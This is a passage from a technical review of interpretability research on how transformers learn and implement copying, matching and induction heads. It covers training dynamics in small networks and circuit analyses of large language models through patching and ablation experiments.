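Two other studies support the view that the parts depend on each other. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads and induction heads appeared together at step 200, just as the loss dropped. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves that, for a shallow transformer on a recognition task, training the attention layer first fails, but training the output layer for one step, then attention for one step, and then the output layer further succeeds. This is likely because changing which tokens a head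 attends to has no useful effect until the output layer responds differently to different content.

### Small benefits before the drop

Training would not start to develop copying or matching if each were completely useless without the other. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show how the process starts in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The network first predicts symbols by how often they have occurred in the input. Later it forms an induction head, and its predictions suddenly improve.

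In a simplified version without MLPs, two numbers account for most of this change. One, δ, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol. The other, β, measures how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol with the copied ones. While both are small, the loss is approximately

L₀ − c_β β − c_δ δ

where L₀ is the loss on the plateau. If the two steps helped only in combination, both coefficients would be zero and the first useful term would contain the product βδ. Instead, both are small but positive.

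Copying helps a little by itself because, averaged over the chains, a symbol is slightly more likely than usual to return after two steps. Matching helps a little before copying has formed because the first layer's average over all earlier symbols contains a faint trace of the immediately preceding one. These two effects make β and δ grow steadily until they are large enough for the loss to drop sharply, which Gibson and colleagues describe as a cliff.

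To test this account, they redrew the second-to-last symbol of each sequence at random, which removes the separate benefit of copying. As predicted, δ then grew in proportion to the square of training time rather than to time itself, because only the growth of β was driving it. The theory also predicts that the plateau lengthens roughly in proportion to N/log N, where N is the sequence length. This held in a transformer trained with plain gradient descent, but other optimizers and positional encodings introduce effects that the theory leaves out.

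*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also found gradual progress behind a sudden change. Induction heads appeared abruptly, but the training examples that influenced them most were spread evenly over training. During the period when the heads emerged, influential examples from earlier or later stages worked as well as those from the period itself. So their sudden appearance doesn't seem to depend on a few special examples arriving at the right time.

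### Learning only to copy

Singh and colleagues found that comparing and writing are learned smoothly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the remaining part, copying, and find that it can appear suddenly even when it is the whole task. Their model has one attention layer with one head. It must output the previous token at every position except the first, where it must output the last token in the sequence.

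The theory uses Bayesian inference to find the most probable attention map after training on P random sequences, given a prior that favors small weights. The calculation reduces the whole map to two quantities: how much the head attends to all positions equally and how much it attends specifically to the previous one.

In softmax attention, more of one means less of the other, because the weights sum to one. Take a sequence of 25 tokens, and suppose that the head gives the previous position a score of s and every other position a score of zero:

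| Score s | Weight on the previous position | Cost of the score (s², in arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 25 |

A small score carries a penalty but barely improves the copying, while a large score carries a larger penalty but copies well. This leaves two competing solutions, one close to uniform attention and one with a high score for the previous position. More data increases the benefit of copying well but doesn't change the penalty. At about 300 sequences in the main example, the copying solution becomes more probable, and the best attention map jumps from near-uniform attention to copying. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes.

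Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights, so the weights don't have to sum to one. With very little data, the best solution is not to use attention at all. With more data, the head begins to attend to every position equally, and the change is continuous. Its attention then shifts gradually to the previous position over several hundred sequences. For sequences of length L and a vocabulary of V tokens, the data needed for copying grows roughly like L(ln L)² with softmax attention and like L^(3/2)·√V with linear attention.

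Networks trained with a standard optimizer matched these predictions closely. Every run with softmax attention reached the predicted solution, but for linear attention Lavie and colleagues report only the runs that reached it. The results compare networks trained separately on different amounts of data, so a jump as the amount of data increases is not the same as a sudden drop during a single training run.

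Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax transformers emerges without a warning signal. That conclusion may be too strong for real training, because their theory doesn't cover two layers. In the two-layer model of Gibson and colleagues, β and δ rise steadily before the loss drops, so measuring them could give advance warning.

#### Several copying patterns

A network may also need to copy from several distances, and it can learn these patterns one after another. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers with one attention layer on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens. Those 12 tokens formed three groups of four, and the nearest group had the most influence.

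At first, all three heads attended to the nearest group. Then one head moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. When all groups had equal influence, the network learned one pattern first and the other two at the same time. Yüksel and colleagues compared the network at each stage with networks that could see only the nearest four or eight tokens. They agreed closely, which indicates that for each group, the network learned where to look and what to write at the same time. With little training data, it learned fewer patterns.

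This is the clearest case of operations being learned separately, because each copying pattern improves the predictions without the others. Learning only part of an induction head improves them only slightly, by the amounts that Gibson and colleagues calculated.

### Competition with memorization

The networks of Gibson and colleagues could also solve their task without matching. Each training sequence came from one of K fixed Markov chains, so a network could memorize the chains, identify which one had produced the input, and recall its probabilities.

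The circuit for this starts with the same copying step as the induction head. An MLP then turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a code, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. A second MLP uses the average to identify the chain and predict the next symbol. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from another chain, the network predicted according to that chain instead. So a head that attends to the previous token doesn't show that a network is building an induction head, because the same copying step can be part of a circuit that never matches equal symbols.

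Which circuit forms depends on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorizes the chains and forms no induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms an induction head first, but memorization later replaces it |
| More than about 7,000 | It forms an induction head and keeps it |

The lower boundary depends on whether an induction head forms before the network memorizes the chains. More chains slow memorization but hardly change how long an induction head takes to form. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the learning of the induction head's copying step roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain in use raised it about tenfold. At 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random starting point split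 into two groups. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had still not formed one after 50,000 steps.

The upper boundary seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. Its value is an estimate, because networks just below it take an extremely long time to switch to memorization. In a simplified memorizing circuit, the limit depended mainly on the length of the averaged vector and the depth of the second MLP.

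A network that can learn matching may therefore still end up without it, either because memorization developed faster or because it prevailed in the long run. The network still has the copying step, which the memorizing circuit also uses. The number of different training examples can thus affect which operations the small trained networks in other studies appear to need.

### Variation between language models

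Chance also affects when language models acquire these operations. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with released checkpoints from throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size, and tested four tasks: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification.

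Some runs of the smaller models never learned string repetition, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although runs of the same size could differ considerably. The probability of the right answer usually stayed low for a long time and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

To test what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took attention maps from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. They ranked the heads by their individual effects, then inserted the maps of up to 16 heads together, which recovered most of the improvement. For string repetition, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

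These results support both sides of the question. The two heads were useful together, as in the experiments with small networks. However, Baherwani and colleagues inserted only the attention maps, and everything the heads wrote still came from the earlier checkpoint. The earlier model could therefore already write suitable content but attended to the wrong positions. This fits the proof that attention cannot be trained first, although that proof concerns a much simpler network.

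The results rest mainly on one prompt per task, and a model could start handling other prompts of the same kind at different points in training. In the largest models, the sets of important heads for two repetition prompts shared on average 23% of their combined members, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen sets. String repetition therefore doesn't behave like a single skill that a model learns for all prompts at once.

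Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on a task in which the right attention map is known. The input has 16 random bits, and each of 16 output bits is the parity of three of them. The network learned the outputs abruptly, one at a time, with plateaus in between, and the order varied between runs. When the researchers increased the attention scores of the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared. The delay therefore came from finding the right positions rather than computing the parity. In a second task, longer inputs lengthened the plateau, and adding heads helped in both tasks. These tasks only require attention by position, so matching heads may behave differently.

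An operation can persist through training while the heads that carry it out change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about one billion active parameters and found induction heads within about the first 2% of training. The first heads to pass Xu's test and the final ones overlapped by only about a third. In one model, the two strongest early heads later lost the induction pattern almost completely, while other heads took over.

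It is unclear from Xu's data whether previous-token heads form before induction heads. In two of the models, both types reached their thresholds at the same checkpoint, and in the third, previous-token heads reached theirs later. But the chosen thresholds were 30 previous-token heads and only three induction heads, and a single previous-token head may be enough for an induction head to work.

### From copying an example to combining definitions

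In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study two broader abilities. They use "copying" to mean reusing the answer from a similar example. This differs from Chen and Zou's copying because a model has to find the example by its content.

Each prompt defines a small invented language. For example, "big" might add the ending -or, "small" -il, "one" -um and "many" -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the last, "big many", with the new word "wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings from the closest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". Because the words and endings change in every prompt, the model can't rely on memorized endings.

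Of 17 fully trained models, six gave clearly more probability to the copied answer, eight gave clearly more to the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia with 12 billion parameters gave the copied answer 80% of the two answers' combined probability, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion gave it 9%.

To see how this preference develops, Yang, Guo and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They also blocked attention from the answer position to either the ending in the closest example or the requested value, here "many", and measured which had more influence on the choice between the two answers. The order was:

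| Ability or change | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies the new word | 11 billion |
| Applies the definition of the first feature | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt shows | 224 billion |
| Applies the definition of the second feature | 338 billion |
| Requested value becomes more influential than the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| Picks the missing combination more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
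| Writes the missing combination on at least 15% of prompts | About 3.6 trillion |

Most of these dates come from curves fitted to the results, and each depends on the chosen threshold, but the gaps between them are large. The model could apply each definition separately more than a trillion tokens before it could reliably combine them. Its use of the prompt also changed long before its accuracy did, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the earlier change.

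The researchers followed 17 training series, and seven ended above chance. OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma met all the criteria for the same order. OLMo-2-13B switched back and forth, and in an older OLMo model the switch became permanent only after accuracy had started to rise. Marin-8B had already passed both stages by its first public checkpoint. None of the ten series that stayed below chance made a lasting switch.

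The order can vary within the same task. When the prompts used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B learned to produce the missing combination before it could reliably write the ones it had seen. When the researchers trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose and the requested value became dominant within about 20 steps, without the long gap between them.

Further experiments suggest that copying was not hiding an ability the models already had. In a small model, the researchers penalized the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer for attending to the closest ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the missing combination. Replacing 3% of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's training text with documents that defined endings and then asked about them raised its success from near zero to nearly 100%. The small model also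 improved when its documents asked only for combinations they had already shown with another word, so it needed practice in looking up and joining definitions, but not in producing combinations it had never seen.

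## Copying, matching and abstraction in large language models

A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and researchers don't know in advance what each one does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) presents a test for one kind, the induction head. The model reads a sequence of random tokens twice, so knowledge of language doesn't help it predict them. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy. A head's score is the average attention weight it gives to these positions. The paper argues that induction heads are central to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better by using information from the prompt.

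The score measures only where a head attends, so most of the studies below also change or remove parts of the model.

### Matching with more context

A plain induction head has trouble when a repeated word has had different continuations. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the head attends to both "Antonio" and "Francisco" the next time "San" appears. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies how models choose between them. The researchers built sequences from a few fixed chunks, such as abc, bca and cba, in random order. The token c is followed by a in bca but by b in cba, so the model has to work out which chunk it is in. The main experiments used eight tokens arranged into four different chunks, each repeated eight times.

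Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, mainly in later layers, came to attend more to the continuation from the right kind of chunk, while earlier induction heads kept attending to all continuations. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely impaired the largest model's. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

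The later heads need information about the surrounding chunk, and Saanum and colleagues used linear probes to find the heads that supply it. Probes on the output of several heads could detect with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the one before. They call these heads context-matching heads. One of them, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token. Without it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but its preference for the right chunk fell almost to the chance level of 33%.

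This result makes sense if the previous position holds more than its own token by layer 13. Copying its vector then also copies information it has collected from earlier tokens, as in the attention-only construction of Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, where the window grows with each layer. The immediately preceding token must have reached the induction head by another path, perhaps through an earlier copying head. The layer-13 head's attention map doesn't show how much the head carries, because it looks the same for one token as for a long history.

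Removing all heads with a probe accuracy above 85% sharply lowered prediction accuracy in all three models, while removing random heads lowered it much less. Saanum and colleagues also tested 16 ordinary sentences, each in two orders. In one, the writer remembers liking the Alamo, so the next word after "San" should be "Antonio". A later induction head attended more to the right continuation, but an early one did not. This test measured only attention, so it doesn't show that the model's answer depended on the later head.

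### Copying tokens and copying words

Language models often split a word into several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, may become "w", "ax" and "wing". An induction head could copy these tokens one at a time, but translating the word requires the meaning of the whole word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads for these two tasks in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

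Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find attention heads that copy whole words and heads that copy single tokens. Each prompt contained random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, and then repeated the random tokens. In a corrupted version, the first half was different, so there was nothing to copy. They patched the output of one head at a time from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the word should begin. A head that carries only the next token should help the model predict the word's first token, while a head that carries the whole word should also help it predict the second. They call heads that help predict the second token "concept induction heads" and heads that help predict the next random token "token induction heads".

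The effect of a single head was tiny. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest concept head raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, and that was about ten times as much as the next strongest. More convincing evidence comes from removing heads in groups, by fixing them at their average output over ordinary text. For Llama-2-7B, the results on lists of ten words were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
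|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Repeat English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |

The model can still repeat English words when either type of head is removed, because it can use the other type. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

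Without its 32 strongest token heads, about 3% of all its attention heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent list comprehension.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens of a repeated word. When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", token heads attend to the first token of its earlier occurrence, as an induction head should. Concept heads attend to the last token, where earlier research found that models tend to store a word's meaning. Some heads do both.

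To find out what information the concept heads output, Feucht and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them in while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. The effect was strongest when they patched 80 heads. They also patched function-vector heads, whose output on examples of a task can make a model perform that task on a new prompt. This changed the output language but not the meaning.

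Chen and Zou's copying and matching operations can describe both routes only if "content" can include results computed by earlier layers. In their constructions, the content is always an input token or a sum of tokens.

#### Names in a prompt

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an even simpler task in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending*. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, short prompts such as "The name printed on the badge is Einstein", followed by a question about the name. They used 100 names and five prompts.

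In the first experiment, the final position could obtain the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never answered correctly when the window was in the first half of its layers. In the second half, the best success rate with the widest window came close to that of the intact model. Two groups of layers mattered most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while the layers around 24 contributed little. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time pointed to the same two groups.

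These success rates include answers that identify the person without repeating the name exactly. He and colleagues also excluded names for which restricting only the surrounding text caused a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that late layers can retrieve who the person is, but not that they can reliably copy the exact tokens by themselves.

In the second experiment, the final position could attend to everything, but the other tokens in the prompt could no longer attend to the name. In almost half the cases, the model gave an inexact name, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the five prompts, many answers were wrong. When asked which item in "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" was a person's name, the model output "Mouse". In these two prompts, the final position now attended much less to the name. When He and colleagues restored this attention to its original strength, almost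 all answers again referred to the right person.

When He and colleagues blocked the final position's attention to the name itself, nearly all answers were wrong. The surrounding tokens therefore generally do not store a copy of the name, unlike the neighbours of an answer after Chen and Zou's copying layer. Instead, the surrounding tokens seem to affect how the final position retrieves the name. Letting them attend to the name in layers 5 and 6 alone was enough to restore many exact answers.

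The one exception was adding "a physicist" after "Einstein", which let the model recover more names from the surrounding text, although most answers were still wrong. A false description did not help, and "a human" barely helped.

### Parsing: the ABA and ABB rules

The best evidence for something like parsing comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, all made from random tokens. With words in place of the random tokens, a prompt might be

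dog tree dog, cup sky cup, pen road

and the answer is "pen", because the examples follow the rule ABA. If they had followed ABB, as in "dog tree tree", the answer would be "road". The model was right 95% of the time.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads determine whether the last token of each example plays the role of A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these roles to predict the role of the missing token. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token in the unfinished example that has this role.

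To find heads of the first two kinds, the researchers patched between pairs of prompts such as "dog tree dog" and "tree dog dog". The final "dog" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If a patch changes the answer from A to B, the head must carry information about the token's role and not just the token. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example.

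The attention maps agreed with the proposal. Here is how the stages compare with Chen and Zou's operations:

| Stage | Where the heads look | What they bring back | Closest operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | From the last token of an example to the equal token before it | That token's place in the example | Parsing |
| Symbolic induction | From the end of the prompt to the last token of each example | The role of that token | Copying or matching |
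| Retrieval | From the end of the prompt to the token with the predicted role | The token itself | No exact equivalent |

The first stage is very close to parsing, since the heads select by equality and output positions. But these positions are relative to the start of each example, whereas Chen and Zou use a separate code for every position in the input. The heads' outputs also still contained some information about the tokens. This doesn't count against the comparison, because Chen and Zou's parsing layer also retains some token information when a token occurs more than once.

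The second stage differs more. In Chen and Zou's in-context template matching, the final question is complete, so the network can compare its pattern with those of the stored questions. In the prompt above, "pen road" fits the start of both ABA and ABB, so there is no pattern to compare, and the model has to learn the rule from the examples and then apply it. The heads could do this by copying, attending to the third place in each example, or by matching, retrieving what followed the roles A and B. Both produce the same attention map here because every example has the same length.

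The third stage has to turn a role back into a token. Chen and Zou's task never requires this, because the network outputs a stored answer. The position the third stage attends to depends on an earlier result, so the operation resembles index lookup in *The Transformer Cookbook*, not copying by a fixed table.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues also removed heads, starting with those that had the largest patching effect. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. In the control experiment, they had to remove almost all heads to get the same result. This comparison favors their result, because the control heads were the ones in the same layers with the smallest patching effect. The patching and removal experiments each used only 20 prompts. They show that the model needs these heads for this task, but not that the heads serve only this purpose.

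Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads, but they seem to be largely the same as function-vector heads. Across all heads in the model, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.13 with the ordinary induction score and 0.82 with the function-vector score.

#### The same task in a smaller model

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on a version of this task with one example. Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, with similar attention maps and patching effects, but the networks had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the vector at the final position held the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts. Over the following layers, a rotation that depended on the rule moved the correct token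 into the part that determines the output.

Only the first stage therefore appeared in both models. Li and Webb suspect that training on more rules, with more uncertainty about which one applies, might produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this.

### Mapping: fixed associations in a head

Chen and Zou's mapping turns a whole sequence into a label stored for it in the weights. Some heads in language models also store associations, but between single tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, find these associations without running the model.

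Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, uses the product W_O W_V, which determines what a head writes. For example, one can multiply the embedding of "France" by this product and then by the model's output matrix, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Paris" is among the highest-scoring tokens, the head would promote "Paris" whenever it attends to "France". Elhelo and Geva did this for 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models. For most relations, they counted the top 10 tokens as the highest-scoring, or the top 25 in Llama.

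They say that a head implements a relation if this works for at least 15% of the pairs. That is a low bar, since such a head may fail for most countries. But the rankings proved useful when Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero and asked the model questions such as "The capital of France is". Some of the results were:

| Relation | Accuracy before | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
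|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Copying a name | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Copying any token | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |

This is strong evidence because the method chose the heads from their weights alone. The damage was very specific for capitals and names, but for comparatives and first letters, performance on other tasks also fell, so some of the heads must have had more than one use.

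These heads resemble mapping in that the weights store the answer in advance. But mapping works on a whole sequence and the final classifier makes the association, whereas a capital-city head needs only one token and stores the association in its own value and output matrices. In Chen and Zou's constructions, these matrices only pass on, move or subtract what the head has collected, and never turn one token into another. Attending to a country and writing its capital therefore requires a fifth operation, or at least a broader definition of copying.

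The closest parallel to the first half of mapping is probably how models handle multi-token words. When the last token of "waxwing" comes to represent the whole word, the model has collected a short sequence into one vector. However, the model later uses this vector for many purposes, not just one classification.

Another limitation of MAPS is that it doesn't use the query and key matrices. A head that copies the previous token and a head that retrieves a matching token can both count as "copying", since both write what they attend to. Some heads also behave differently depending on the context. In Llama-3.1-8B, Elhelo and Geva compared the MAPS scores with what the heads wrote. For capitals, the correlation was 0.85 whether the heads could attend only to the country or to the whole prompt. For a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the whole prompt.

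Theoretical constructions usually give each step its own head, but real models don't have this one-to-one correspondence. Elhelo and Geva found that a single head tends to implement more relations in smaller models. In the Llama-3.1 models, where several heads share the same keys and values, heads in one group often implement the same or similar relations. Using GPT-4o, they could describe the main operation of 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. One of these heads maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year".

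### Three ways to look up one answer

The prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" is an everyday version of the lookup in "A=1 B=2 A=". Earlier studies had concluded that language models answer such questions by position, first finding that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieving the person from that clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that this method works well only for short lists, and that models combine it with two others.

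They separated the methods by patching between two prompts. In the first, the model should say what Tim loves, and in the second what Ann loves:

| Clause | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

They took the vector at the final position of the second prompt, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the first. The new answer reveals what the vector contained:

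- If it is "jam", the vector contained the position, "second clause". This is the positional mechanism.
- If it is "ale", the vector contained the name Ann, which the model then looked up. This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it is "pie", the vector contained a pointer to the answer itself. This is the reflexive mechanism.

If the answer is still "tea", the patch had no effect. An answer of "pie" is ambiguous because the vector might already have contained the finished answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked the reflexive mechanism in a separate experiment.

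Gemma-2-2B relied on position for the first and last clauses in a list of 20. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the right one, as if the positional signal were imprecise. The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combines all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities, and leaving out any of the three made it less accurate.

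Only the lexical mechanism is matching in Chen and Zou's sense. The positional mechanism uses content to find a position and then reads whatever is there, like the pointer method that Elhage and colleagues describe for induction heads.

The reflexive mechanism exists because ordinary language models have a mask that prevents each position from attending to anything on its right. For "What does Tim love?", the position of "tea" can collect the name "Tim" from its left, and a later head can match on it. For "Who loves tea?", the model would have to store "tea" at the position of "Tim", but the mask prevents this because "tea" is on the right. The model instead has to find "tea", get a pointer to "Tim" from there, and follow it. Chen and Zou's simplified model has no mask, so it doesn't have this problem.

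A network can therefore use more than one method to solve the lookup. A patching experiment on a list of two pairs could find a clean positional mechanism and still be misleading about how the same model handles 20 pairs.

### Heads that depend on context

Copying follows a fixed rule, while matching depends on what the prompt contains. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to measure this difference for every head. They ran GPT-2 Small on two million tokens of web text and recorded how much attention each head gives, on average, from one kind of token to another, such as from "was" to "October". From these averages, they predict what a head will write, given only which tokens are in the prompt and not their order. They then rank all 144 heads by how far their actual output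 differs from the prediction:

| Kind of head | Heads | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Moves information about positions | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 |
| Induction | 3 | 9, 15 and 17 |
| Name mover | 5 | 11, 12, 13, 18 and 20 |
| Previous-token | 4 | Near the bottom |
| Duplicate-token | 4 | Near the bottom |

Name-mover heads write "Mary" in the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Duplicate-token heads attend to tokens equal to the current one, so they select positions by the same rule as parsing and matching.

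In an induction circuit, the head that copies the previous token is therefore among the most predictable, while the head that uses the copy is among the least. The same is true of duplicate-token heads and the name movers that depend on them. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that, in general, the first step has to treat every position alike because it runs before the model has computed what to look up, so only the second step can depend on the particular question. Their hypothesis fits the order of copying and matching in Chen and Zou's network for question answering.

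Previous-token heads do not depend only on which tokens they see. In any single sentence, such a head gives all its attention to one position, and the prediction misses this badly. These errors cancel out in the score, which compares averages over many sentences, because the prediction already reflects how often one token follows another. A description based only on tokens is more accurate for duplicate-token heads, because the kind of token does determine where they attend.

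Surprisingly, the top of the ranking also includes five heads that move positions. For these heads, 90% to 99% of the variation in what they write for a given token concerns position. Three attend to the start of the text, one mostly to the previous token, and one to many positions. Selecting by position and writing positions is the one combination that Chen and Zou's four operations leave out. Such heads are evidently useful in GPT-2, although the ranking does not show what the model uses them for.

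Adler and colleagues also replaced the output of every head with its prediction and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss rose by 9.2 on prompts that require an induction head, 9.9 on prompts that show a few examples of a task, and 2.4 on ordinary text. It fell by 0.8 on random tokens, where there is nothing to look up. So most of what attention contributes to lookups depends on context that these averaged predictions don't capture.

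### The same result without attention

All these studies look for operations in attention heads, but the MLPs could perform part of the computation. Li and Webb tested the extreme case by training a network with no attention on the ABA and ABB task. The network received all five tokens as one long vector and passed them through four MLP layers. It learned the task but needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

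To test whether the network represented the rule abstractly, Li and Webb averaged its internal vectors over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the vectors for a new prompt, and counted a flip if the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, every answer flipped, both in the transformer and in all five runs of the network without attention. The result was the same on a second task, a lookup with two pairs, such as "A 1 B 2 A".

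This is consistent with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that networks without attention fail on unseen symbols, because Li and Webb tested new combinations of tokens from the same vocabulary, not tokens missing from training.

A network can also solve the task without passing the flip test. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, transformers reached high accuracy on new prompts, but just 5% of their answers flipped. After much longer training, that share rose sharply.

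The flip test can show that a network stores the rule separately from the tokens, but not which parts of the network computed the rule. Li and Webb say they don't know how the network without attention does so. In a language model, attention must first bring the tokens together, but an MLP could then compare them, as in the one-layer networks of Boix-Adserà and colleagues. Yang, Campbell and colleagues first searched Llama3-70B layer by layer, patching the outputs of the attention heads and the MLPs together, and then tested the heads one at a time. Their results show that the model needs the heads they found, but not how much the MLPs contribute between the three stages.
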